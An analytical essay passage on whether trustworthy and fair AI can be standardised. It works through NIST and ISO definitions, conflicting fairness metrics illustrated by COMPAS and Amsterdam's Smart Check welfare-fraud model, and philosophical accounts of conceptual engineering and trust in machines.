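A second instruction, an executive order of 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis published the next day, Dickey says the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST now describes part of its work as testing for "Trustworthy SI", though the team responsible for the framework has kept "AI" in its name. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reported in December that some agencies still used the old term. Deleting a characteristic would change what NIST considers trustworthy, but renaming the technology does not.

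Suppose a bank's lending model is accurate and secure but unfair to one group of applicants. It falls short on one characteristic in the 2023 list. If a later edition dropped fairness, the model would meet the whole list, although its code was unchanged and the applicants were no better off. Anyone who thinks trustworthiness means deserving trust would have to say that one of the editions was wrong. The change makes more sense if the list records which properties a government wants companies to work on.

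Government influence over such a list can be legitimate. NIST wrote the first edition after three workshops and public comment on two drafts, but workshop participants are not elected. If choosing the characteristics is partly a choice of values, an elected administration can reasonably claim a say in what a federal agency recommends. The framework is also voluntary, so companies can keep using the 2023 list. But the White House ordered the deletions without any new finding about AI systems, which makes it hard to cite the list as settled expert knowledge of what makes AI trustworthy.

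ISO's definition is less vulnerable to this kind of change because it contains so little that could be removed. A government that stopped caring about fairness could tell the committee that its expectations had changed, without needing to amend the definition.

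## The argument that a contested concept cannot be standardised

ISO's definition of trustworthiness can stay open as long as it serves only as vocabulary. A standard that gives a product legal standing has to lead to verdicts. If trustworthiness, or something it includes, is essentially contested, a short argument suggests that no standard can do this without taking sides:

1. A standard must let independent assessors reach the same verdict on the same system.
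2. They can do so only if the standard contains one settled conception of what they are assessing.
3. An essentially contested concept has no conception that all reasonable parties must accept.
4. Therefore any standard for such a concept either fails to settle verdicts or imposes one side's conception on everyone else.

Trustworthy AI does not clearly meet Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Fairness comes much closer, and the European and American accounts of trustworthy AI both include it, so it is the best test case for the argument.

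The conclusion is weaker than the claim that a contested concept cannot be standardised, because a committee can always choose one conception, write tests for it and publish the result. To rule this out, the argument needs a fifth premise, either that imposing one side's conception doesn't count as standardising the concept or that a committee has no right to impose it. The first version is about meaning, since a standard for one conception of fairness may be a standard for something narrower than fairness. The second is about authority, and would hold even if the committee had chosen the best conception.

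Safety standards are a possible counterexample to the argument, since "safe" is also an evaluative word and committees have written such standards for decades. But their record is only limited evidence that standardisation will work for fairness. People who argue about whether a toy is safe mostly agree on what the harm would be, such as a child choking on a loose part, and disagree about how small the risk has to be. People who argue about fairness also disagree about what the harm is. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* adds that before the AI Act, nobody had used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

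### The Commission's checklist

The first premise describes what European standards are for. Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards likewise requires reproducible tests and no room for arbitrary choices.

The checklist also matters before the Commission sees the final text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023), the secretary of the drafting committee must submit the completed checklist with the draft. If it is missing, the central office rejects the draft, and it cannot go to public enquiry or a final vote. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had used the same criteria in February 2025 to review every draft standard for the AI Act. One of the main problems they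 found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Another criterion is that a standard should avoid interpreting the law, which is especially difficult when the law's terms are contested. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for possible biases in their data and, as *Standardised bias?* notes, leaves much of the technical detail to the standards bodies. If the drafters decide which differences between groups count as bias, they are arguably interpreting the law, but if they leave the question open, each assessor will have to decide.

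Drafters have some room between these two criteria, because they could call the choice of a measure a technical detail, and an assessor who chooses one for good reasons is not choosing arbitrarily. But a second assessor might have equally good reasons to choose a different measure, and the provider's result would then depend on which assessor it hired. The first premise is hard to deny for any standard that creates a presumption of conformity.

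### From a concept to a score

The second premise is that assessors need one settled conception. Political scientists often have to measure ideas such as democracy, so they have a useful way of explaining why. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels. The *background concept* is the range of meanings people associate with a word. The *systematised concept* is the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. An *indicator* is a procedure for scoring cases, and the *scores* are its results.

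For a model that flags benefit claims for investigation, the background concept might be fairness. An agency could systematise it as the principle that innocent people in every group should face the same risk of being flagged. Its indicator could be the percentage flagged among people whom a full investigation would clear, and the scores would be each group's percentage. Researchers also work back up the levels. If a score looks strange, they might change the indicator or realise that they had defined the concept badly.

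Adcock and Collier ask whether Mexico before 2000, when one party had governed for decades, deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy. Someone who objects to the score may think the indicator doesn't capture the chosen definition, or that the definition itself is wrong. Only the first is an objection to the measurement. They recommend keeping the two objections separate, especially for contested concepts, because a score that is valid for one meaning may be invalid for another. Without a systematised concept, meaning a specific chosen definition, there is nothing to check the score against, which is good support for the second premise.

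They also warn that the choice of definition is not completely free. The background concept limits the plausible options at any given time, so a committee could not define a fair model as one that runs quickly. Within those limits, they think researchers should defend a definition by its purpose, not by claiming that the word itself rules out the alternatives.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies similar ideas to computer systems. One of its examples is a plain measurement failure in Britain's Universal Credit system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a one-month period. Two monthly salaries of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall within the same period, so the system would treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and cut the benefit. People could see that this was wrong without a theory of justice because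 everyone agreed on what a monthly income is.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is essentially contested. In some traditions of measurement, researchers cannot validate a measure until people agree on a single understanding of the concept. Jacobs and Wallach follow other traditions, which only require researchers to say which understanding they are measuring. They also want researchers to examine the consequences of using a measure, because a measure can change the behaviour it records. For example, American schools that judged teachers by their pupils' test results encouraged them to teach to the test.

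Jacobs and Wallach's main claim is that many disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about values. Presenting them as mathematics makes it harder for the people most affected to take part. This supports the third premise, but it also suggests a way round the argument, because a committee can state which understanding of the concept it has adopted even if nobody is obliged to share it.

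### A model that passes one fairness test and fails another

Suppose a welfare agency has two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 20 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 10 per cent. In each group, the agency's model finds 60 per cent of the fraud, and half of the people it flags are guilty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people | 200 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 800 | 900 |
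| Guilty people flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Innocent people flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Share of fraud found | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged people who are guilty | 50% | 50% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 15% | 6.7% |

One standard might require that a flag be equally reliable in both groups, a condition known as predictive parity. The model meets this standard because half of its flags are correct in each group. It would fail a standard requiring that innocent people in both groups face the same risk of being flagged, because that risk is more than twice as high in group A. Both tests are reproducible and objectively verifiable, so the agency cannot choose between them on those grounds.

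Better engineering would not necessarily remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects the quantities in the table:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the share of the group that is guilty. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent people flagged, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are guilty, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of guilty people the model misses. The guilty people flagged make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person flagged, gives the share of the group that is innocent and flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of the group that is innocent, gives the FPR.

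In group A, this gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. In group B, it gives 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 per cent. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the rates of fraud.

The agency could equalise the false positive rates, but then the groups would differ in the share of frauds found or in the reliability of the flags. If it brought group A's rate down to 6.7 per cent and flags were still right half the time, it would find only 53 of the 200 frauds in group A, or 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in group B. If it somehow kept finding 60 per cent of frauds in both groups, 69 per cent of flagged people in group A would be guilty, compared with 50 per cent in group B.

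Equalising the rates can also fail to help anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the false positive rates are 26.7 per cent in one group and 9.3 per cent in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold raises its rate to 26.9 per cent. The rates are now almost equal because the system flags nearly three times as many innocent people in the second group, and nobody in the first group is better off.

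The conflict disappears if both groups have the same rate of fraud, or if the model makes no mistakes. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), it also disappears if the model never flags an innocent person, even if it misses some guilty ones. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) adds that equal detection and equally reliable flags are compatible as long as the false positive rates can differ, as they do in the table. The size of the conflict depends on the gap between the groups' fraud rates. If those rates were 11 and 10 per cent, the false positive rates would be 7.4 and 6.7 per cent, and the model could pass both tests under a standard with a small tolerance.

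Some of the gap may come from the records. An agency that has investigated group A more closely will have found more fraud there, whatever the true rates are. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach explain that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Better records could shrink the gap between the groups, but if a real difference remained, someone would still have to choose between the tests.

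COMPAS also made this conflict well known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida. In that data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Given those rates and equally reliable ratings, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable, so both sides had described the tool correctly.

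*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects that the false positive rate is a poor measure of how well a group is treated. Suppose that 800 more people from group A apply for benefits, all honest and with finances so simple that the model flags none of them. The group's false positive rate falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent, but the model still wrongly flags the same 120 people. This is a good objection, and it shows that argument can weaken the case for a particular metric. It doesn't establish that predictive parity is the right metric, because the paper also argues that calibration, a closely related condition, is not enough to prevent discrimination. Someone who minds that innocent people in group A bear more of the burden could accept the objection and look for a better measure of that burden.

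### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam faced this choice when it began developing Smart Check in 2019, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow.

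Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the model's first version. An application is "wrongly flagged" here if the model selected it but it did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
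| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but the last showed bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. A gap that wide meant the measures were bound to disagree. Those rates came from the city's own labelling, which it admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

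The city chose the second measure, the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, since officials can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. To reduce the bias, the city weighted the applications in the training data according to the applicant's nationality and whether the application had warranted investigation. This made the shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in the last measure widened, and so did the gap between how often the model wrongly flagged full-time parents and other applicants.

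When the city tested the revised model on live applications in 2023, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, and they were about as likely to find something as when caseworkers chose the cases. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

The trial is good evidence that fairness measures can conflict in practice, but that conflict does not explain why the pilot failed. The city had settled on one conception of fairness, and a model that satisfied it on old data did not satisfy it on new applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging people was probably too low, and found the reversed bias harder to explain. Both would have been problems even if everyone had agreed on what fairness meant. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone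 won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (April 2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If she is right, a test before launch cannot rule out discrimination, whichever metric it uses.

The city's advisers also disagreed. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, wanted it stopped. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. This objection applies to every metric in the table, because the council questioned whether the city should score applicants at all.

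### Choosing one meaning for one purpose

A committee could accept all three premises and choose a conception anyway, as Amsterdam did. This reply denies the additional premise that imposing one side's conception is unacceptable. Unlike a deliberate attempt to revise the concept, the committee's choice would only specify what "fair" means in one document and leave its ordinary meaning alone. Laws often do the same. People disagree about when a child becomes an adult, but election officials need a voting age, so the law sets one.

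Political science gives some reason to think that a contested concept can be standardised. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures and left out the content of policy, which earlier theories had considered central. As Adcock and Collier note, this definition has been very influential, although some scholars still want one that includes social and economic outcomes. Researchers studying whether democracy reduces inequality have a reason to prefer the narrow version, because a definition that already included equality would make the question pointless.

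Researchers who dislike Schumpeter's definition can use another one. Providers of high-risk AI have much less freedom, since most are likely to treat the harmonised standards as the law. The people their systems assess have no choice. In the earlier example, an innocent person in group A could learn that the agency's model had passed a fairness standard and reasonably think that the standard did not cover the unfairness that affected them. A committee can make the certification less misleading by naming "predictive parity" instead of "fairness", but that doesn't reduce the person's risk of being flagged.

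The reply works best when the purpose is narrow, but the AI Act's standards have to cover recruitment, exams, credit and much else. Bisconti and Galisai suggest writing general standards that describe families of tests, with a separate profile for each sector that sets the targets. A welfare profile could use a measure suited to wrongful investigations, and a medical profile could use one suited to missed diagnoses. This makes the choice of measure more defensible, but committees that have struggled to finish the general standards would have to make that choice many times.

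### Standardising only the measurable parts

A committee could instead leave trustworthiness undefined and write tests for accuracy, robustness and other properties that engineers know how to measure. On this reply, the third premise holds for trustworthy AI as a whole but not for the parts a standard would cover. This is a good reply for accuracy, because two assessors can measure how many tumours a model misses without agreeing on what makes AI trustworthy.

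Keeping only the properties that can be measured works less well for fairness, because a property can be easy to measure and still be contested. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) looked for ways to score AI systems on the seven requirements of the *Ethics Guidelines*, and based their main findings on 63 publications. They found the most developed metrics for fairness and could offer mainly starting points for the other six requirements. A committee that kept only the properties with established metrics would therefore keep one of the most contested ones, and could drop others, such as effects on society, only because researchers had not yet found a good way to score them.

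The available metrics may also miss part of what people mean by fairness. Jacobs and Wallach point out that most metrics compare numbers between groups within a single system, whereas many philosophical and legal accounts of fairness depend on an idea of justice. A lender could have equal error rates for every group and still refuse loans to people who are poor because of past discrimination. A committee that leaves justice out because it is hard to measure also favours some accounts of fairness over others.

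This reply fails entirely for objections like the Participation Council's. The council objected to using the model at all, so it would have objected however well the model scored on each component.

### Standardising the process

Many AI standards tell organisations what steps to take without specifying the result. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, distinguishes these process-based standards from outcome-based ones, which set targets for the system. A process-based standard might require a human rights impact assessment, a record of where the data came from, or consultation with the people affected. Auditors can agree on whether an organisation did these things even if they disagree about whether its system is fair.

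This reply denies the first premise as it stands. Assessors would only have to agree on whether the provider followed the steps, not on the system itself. Two welfare agencies could follow the same process, choose opposite fairness measures, give good reasons for their choices, and both pass. That could be the right result for a concept on which reasonable people disagree. A careful process can also give the losing side a reason to accept the outcome, just as people may accept a verdict they dislike if the trial was fair.

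Schiff warns that badly designed process standards lead to superficial compliance. Amsterdam is a more worrying case because its compliance was thorough and still didn't produce a fair model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted academics, audited the model extensively for bias, chose an explainable algorithm and asked welfare recipients for their views. This process led to several improvements, such as fewer variables. It also led the city to measure its own caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do, and to stop when the pilot went badly. But a certificate issued just before the pilot would have given applicants false reassurance.

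Process standards can also depend on contested concepts. A standard that requires "adequate" consultation has to define "adequate". Amsterdam's council met officials three times and persuaded them to drop age as a variable, but the city continued despite the council's objection. Some people would call that adequate consultation, while others would say the city had ignored the objection.

Schiff's chapter draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards. The first of the five problems it identifies is the difficulty of turning contested concepts such as fairness, well-being and transparency into usable requirements. The number of standards shows that committees can write and publish them. It is weaker evidence that those standards settle anything, since many of them overlap and organisations struggle to choose between them. If one document had settled what a fair system is, there would be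 less reason to write others. But rivalry between standards bodies and governments, which Schiff also describes, could produce the same proliferation for concepts that nobody contests.

Schiff finds that even standards that deal partly with outcomes tend not to set numerical thresholds. The ISO/IEC reports on bias and robustness, for example, often do not give precise ones. The first half of the argument's conclusion would lead us to expect committees that don't want to impose a conception of trustworthy AI to publish documents like these, which leave open whether a system is trustworthy.

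### Disclosure and local judgement

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe three pathways for standards under the AI Act. In the first, standards bodies answer the hard moral questions themselves, which raises the problem of their democratic legitimacy. In the second, they follow existing consensus, which leaves the unresolved questions to developers and users. Laux and colleagues prefer the third, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for technical testing, documentation and public reporting, and local stakeholders would use the information to make the moral decisions.

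For the fraud model, such a standard would require the provider to publish the whole table, including the 15 and 6.7 per cent. It would not settle whether the difference was acceptable, which an elected city council could decide after hearing from claimants. On this reply, as on the process reply, the first premise is false, because assessors have to agree only on whether the figures are complete and correct. This reply also answers the objection about authority, since the people choosing between the conceptions would have a better claim to do so than a technical committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in 2023 that neither the AI Act's text nor its technical standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions behind the Act's requirements. If so, a standard that leaves those questions visibly open is better than one that appears to answer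 them.

A committee would still have to decide what providers must disclose. Publishing every measure for every possible group would overwhelm readers, and any shorter list favours some concerns over others. If a standard required disclosure only of how reliable the flags were, nobody outside the agency would learn that innocent people in group A faced twice the risk. But choosing what to report is a smaller imposition than choosing what to permit, and people on both sides of the fairness dispute can usually agree that the other side's figures should be public.

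The published information can also mislead. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, correctly lists the tool as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it gives no results from the pilot. Journalists found those results by asking for the code and having the city run their tests on its data. A disclosure standard would need to require updates and some independent checking, and most city councils could not do that checking themselves.

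Information does not give local stakeholders the power to act on it, either. Amsterdam's Participation Council knew enough to object but could not stop the project. Laux and colleagues want the information to reach people "with the legitimacy to make complex normative decisions", but a standard cannot give anyone that legitimacy. A law would have to set out who decides and what happens if they refuse.

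Selling across the European market would also be harder if Amsterdam could accept a model that Rotterdam rejected on moral grounds, because a provider could meet the disclosure standard and still not know where it could sell. This may be tolerable for public services, since cities already choose what to buy. It is less clear who the local stakeholders would be for a recruitment tool that a company uses in twenty countries. An authority also needs more than a table of error rates to decide whether that tool breaks the law.

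### Agreement on cases without agreement on theory

The second premise may require more agreement than assessors need. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on a particular outcome or a modest rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. One of his examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its members disagreed about whether punishment should give offenders what they deserve or deter crime, so they started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past. They produced detailed, usable rules for just punishment, a concept philosophers have debated for centuries.

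Standards committees could work in a similar way. Lighthouse Reports found that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients using their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Someone who wants flags to be equally reliable across groups and someone who wants innocent people in each group to be burdened equally could both support a rule against scoring clothes. They could also agree to fail any model that flags one group less reliably and also flags more of that group's innocent members. Two assessors could apply these rules consistently, even though the rules contain no single conception of fairness.

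Starting from past practice also has risks. If judges had been too harsh on some offenders, the average sentence would preserve some of that harshness. A model trained on past investigations can likewise learn the investigators' prejudices. People may also agree only because those who would object are not on the committee.

Even a good agreement of this kind leaves out the hardest cases. The fraud model in the worked example passes one test and fails the other, so a rule that excludes only models failing both tests would not exclude it. The committee would then have to either treat the model as fair enough, which would mean siding with predictive parity, or say that the standard doesn't cover the point. The AI Act allows the second option, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements it covers. The provider itself would then have to defend the difference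 between 15 and 6.7 per cent, and an authority or a court might have to decide whether the defence was good enough.

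## Whether conceptual engineering can settle what trustworthy AI means

A standards committee that chooses one conception of trustworthy AI needs a way to defend its choice, and conceptual engineering offers one. Philosophers who practise it treat concepts as tools that people can assess and improve, so they ask what people should mean by "trustworthy" as well as what they already mean by it. In the best-known example, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. *Making Trust Safe for AI* (Viehoff, 2023) explains that the astronomers chose the definition because it fitted the best theories of how planets form.

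### Explication, purpose and control

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, a method in which a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He set four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, and have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it. It should also be as simple as the other criteria allow. "Temperature" does well on all four as a replacement for "warm". A new concept can be less similar to the old one if that makes it more fruitful. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the animals left in the class had far more in common.

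Existing definitions of trustworthiness meet some of these criteria better than others. ISO's definition is simple but not exact, because it leaves open whose expectations count. Engineers define reliability as the probability of performing without failure. That definition is exact and fruitful, but it is less similar to what people mean by "trustworthy", since a hiring tool can reliably reject good candidates from one part of town.

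Carnap wrote for scientists, who already want exact concepts. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) argues that precision and consistency do not generally give other people a reason to accept an engineered concept. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no reason to adopt a committee's definition merely because it is exact. Queloz thinks conceptual engineers have to look at what the concept does for the people who use it.

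In a 2000 paper on gender and race, Sally Haslanger asked what we want these concepts for. Her purpose was to end oppression, so she proposed defining "woman" by a subordinate social position, although she knew this departed from ordinary usage. Her question allows for moral and political purposes that Carnap's criteria leave out. The answer also depends on who is asking. A regulator that wants to compare products and a campaigner who wants to protect job applicants could design different concepts of trustworthy AI, and both concepts could be well designed.

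Herman Cappelen, a leading figure in conceptual engineering, doubts that anyone can bring redesigned concepts into use, though he recommends trying. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argued that the processes that change meanings are too obscure and complex to control. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, note that he applies this argument to whole societies as well as to individual philosophers.

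### Revising, replacing or abandoning the term

A conceptual engineer could propose revising, replacing or abandoning the concept of "trustworthy AI". Revising it would mean keeping the term but giving it a better definition, as Simion and Kelp do when they tie trustworthiness to a system's function. Replacing it would mean using several narrower terms, so that certifiers would call a system "robust" or "subject to human oversight" but never "trustworthy". Abandoning it would mean no longer applying the language of trust to AI, and keeping it for people and perhaps companies. Ryan takes this last approach in recommending that we speak of reliable AI.

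Replacing a concept with narrower terms works only if those terms divide the subject usefully. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, point out that a concept can be split pointlessly, for example by defining "a-justice" for decision procedures whose names begin with A to M and "b-justice" for the rest. They think a split is worth making when the parts serve different functions and follow a real pattern in the world. Responsibility for a self-driving car's accident divides well into causal and moral responsibility, because a person can have either without the other and we want to know about them for different reasons.

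Robustness and fairness pass this test. A hiring tool can withstand every attack and still be unfair, and an assessor needs different evidence for each property. But someone with five separate certificates for a system still has to decide whether together they show that it is worth using.

The case for abandoning the term depends on what people would lose if they could no longer call a machine trustworthy or untrustworthy. Viehoff's article is the most careful attempt to find out.

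### Four jobs for a concept of trust

Viehoff compares two families of accounts of trust. On agent-only accounts, including Baier's and Hawley's, only something with advanced capacities, such as having motives or making commitments, can be trusted or distrusted. On wider accounts, tools and software can be trusted or distrusted too. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, holds that trusting something means relying on it with an "unquestioning attitude", so a climber can trust a rope. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò similarly hold that trusting something means relying on it without seeking further information about whether it can do the job.

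The two sides disagree about which cases are central, so a direct appeal to intuition would not settle the matter. Viehoff therefore looks for functions that both sides expect a concept of trust to serve, and finds four.

| Job | Agent-only accounts | Wider accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trust from reliance | Trust adds an expectation about the other party's motives or commitments | Trust adds a disposition not to check |
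| Explain behaviour | Being trusted motivates people to cooperate | People can make plans once they stop checking each other and their tools |
| Make sense of emotional responses | Betrayal | Shock at a sudden reversal |
| Account for distrust | Doubt that someone will keep a commitment | A disposition to keep checking |

Agent-only accounts at first seem better at separating trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his walks, and on a wider account they began to trust him as soon as they stopped checking whether he would appear. That sounds wrong to anyone who accepts Baier's example. Viehoff replies that both distinctions help people decide what to do. It is useful to know whether my trust in you will motivate you, and also whether I can safely stop watching, since nobody could get through a day while checking every floorboard.

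Viehoff finds that neither the narrower nor the wider kind of account of trust is clearly better at explaining behaviour. People often do what others trust them to do because they notice the trust and want to live up to it, and the narrower accounts capture this. The wider accounts explain less about motivation, but they also cover the way people build phones and other tools into their lives, and they assume less about the thing trusted.

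The wider accounts have more difficulty explaining emotional responses, because betrayal seems to require a betrayer. Viehoff observes that people often don't feel betrayed when trust between them fails. A lecturer whose student misses an online appointment is only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow breaks during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff concludes that the essential element is surprise at the sudden reversal of an expectation, which machines can cause as well as people. This is the weakest step in the comparison, because surprise does not distinguish trust from watchful reliance. A traveller who checks the departure board every two minutes can still be surprised by a cancellation. Surprise also need not involve anyone who owes the injured person an explanation, whereas betrayal does.

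Both sides can account for distrust. On Hawley's view, I distrust you if I think you have a commitment and I don't rely on you to keep it. If you have no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. On Nguyen's view, I distrust something if I keep questioning whether it will perform, even if I rely on it because I have no alternative. If I have no disposition either way, I neither trust nor distrust it.

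Viehoff concludes that either family would serve a community well, provided that everyone used the same concept and knew which one. This seriously weakens the category-mistake argument for abandoning the term. If a coherent concept of trust covers machines and does most of what people want from such a concept, critics have to show that using it would do harm.

The wider concept may not suit European law. If trusting means not checking, a trustworthy system is presumably one that people can safely leave unchecked, yet the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The concept and the Act are compatible if some people check the system while others do not. For example, a patient could reasonably stop questioning a diagnostic model because a doctor still questions it. A definition based on this concept would have to specify who may stop checking and who must continue.

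### Whether people need to be able to distrust machines

Critics such as Ryan and Al think the wider usage does harm. Like Freiman, they fear that people will call AI trustworthy and then treat it as sharing responsibility when something goes wrong. Viehoff explains the problem using Haslanger's distinction between the concept people believe they are using and the one their behaviour reveals. School staff may believe that "parent" means a biological parent but address their letters to whoever looks after the child. Similarly, people might apply "trust" to AI in the wide sense but draw conclusions from the narrow one.

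Viehoff answers that this confusion may be rarer than critics suppose, and cites research in which people who were willing to assess AI agents for trustworthiness were no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. But the evidence is mixed, as Viehoff also cites experiments in which young adults attributed more agency and responsibility to apparently autonomous technology than older people did. Where confusion does exist, teachers and journalists could remove it either by persuading people to stop talking about trust in AI or by explaining that trusting a machine involves less than trusting a friend.

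Viehoff's most original argument is that people who accept the agent-only concept can decline to rely on a machine but cannot properly distrust it. Something can be untrustworthy only if it is the kind of thing that could be trustworthy. Viehoff thinks this is a serious loss when large companies supply technology that is hard to understand to people who are more or less forced to use it. Anger and suspicion can be useful in that position, even if a philosopher would say they are aimed at the wrong thing.

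An obvious reply is that people can distrust the company instead. Viehoff uses the same reasoning against another account, arguing that someone who feels betrayed by a phone's engineer must have been trusting the engineer and not the phone. It is hard to see why this reasoning should hold for betrayal but not for distrust. A doctor who thinks a supplier is honest but its model is erratic can also say that the model needs watching, without mentioning distrust. Using "trust" and "distrust" only for agents therefore loses less than Viehoff suggests.

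Criticism of an AI system loses some force when "unreliable" replaces "untrustworthy". "Unreliable" is a complaint about performance, so it doesn't apply to a fraud model that reliably finds what the agency wants. A claimant can still call that model "untrustworthy", meaning that it fails people it ought to serve. Viehoff compares this to "therapeutic" trust, as when a parent trusts a teenager with the house partly to make the teenager more responsible. Designers could similarly learn from public distrust of a machine that people expect more from it than performance.

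That effect depends on the moral overtones of the word, so it would fade if everyone adopted a concept of trust that meant only "not checking". Viehoff therefore leans towards Philip Nickel's moderate account, in which trusting a machine means giving it discretion over something valuable and expecting it to serve its proper purpose, while its designers take the blame for failure. The AI Act similarly sets requirements for systems and gives the duties to providers. But Viehoff presents the case for keeping distrust as a judgement about likely effects, which more evidence could overturn. One reason for caution, mentioned in a footnote to the article, is a 2022 study in which laypeople seemed more likely to trust untrustworthy AI agents than untrustworthy humans.

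### From a conception of fairness to a metric

An assessor who accepts that machines can be trustworthy still has to decide what to measure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp try to connect contested concepts with numbers in two steps. First, the assessor starts with the concept's "normative function", meaning what makes the concept worth having, and chooses the conception that best serves it in the given setting. The assessor then breaks that conception into measurable elements and defends each element and its weight.

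Their main example is a bank that uses AI to approve loans. The concept is fairness, and they describe its function as guiding how people treat each other, so as to promote social harmony and trust. The conception comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities are acceptable only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off most. Applying this conception to loans means asking which outcome does the most damage to the finances of the worst-off group.

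In simulations by Liu and colleagues (2018), requiring the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group often hurt the group the rule seemed to help, because the bank met the requirement by lending to people who could not repay. Defaulting left those borrowers much worse off than a refusal would have. The most harmful mistake for an applicant is therefore a false positive, which here means a loan to someone who will default. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that the bank should equalise the false positive rate across groups, and preferably keep it low. This rate is the share of people unable to repay who get a loan anyway.

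This metric fits Rawls imperfectly. Rawls cared about how well off the poorest are, and a bank could equalise the rates by making more bad loans to the richer group, which would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept this, but they prefer the false positive rate partly because developers know how to build it into a model's training. They say that if it ever diverges from the poorer group's financial position, the financial position is the better measure of fairness.

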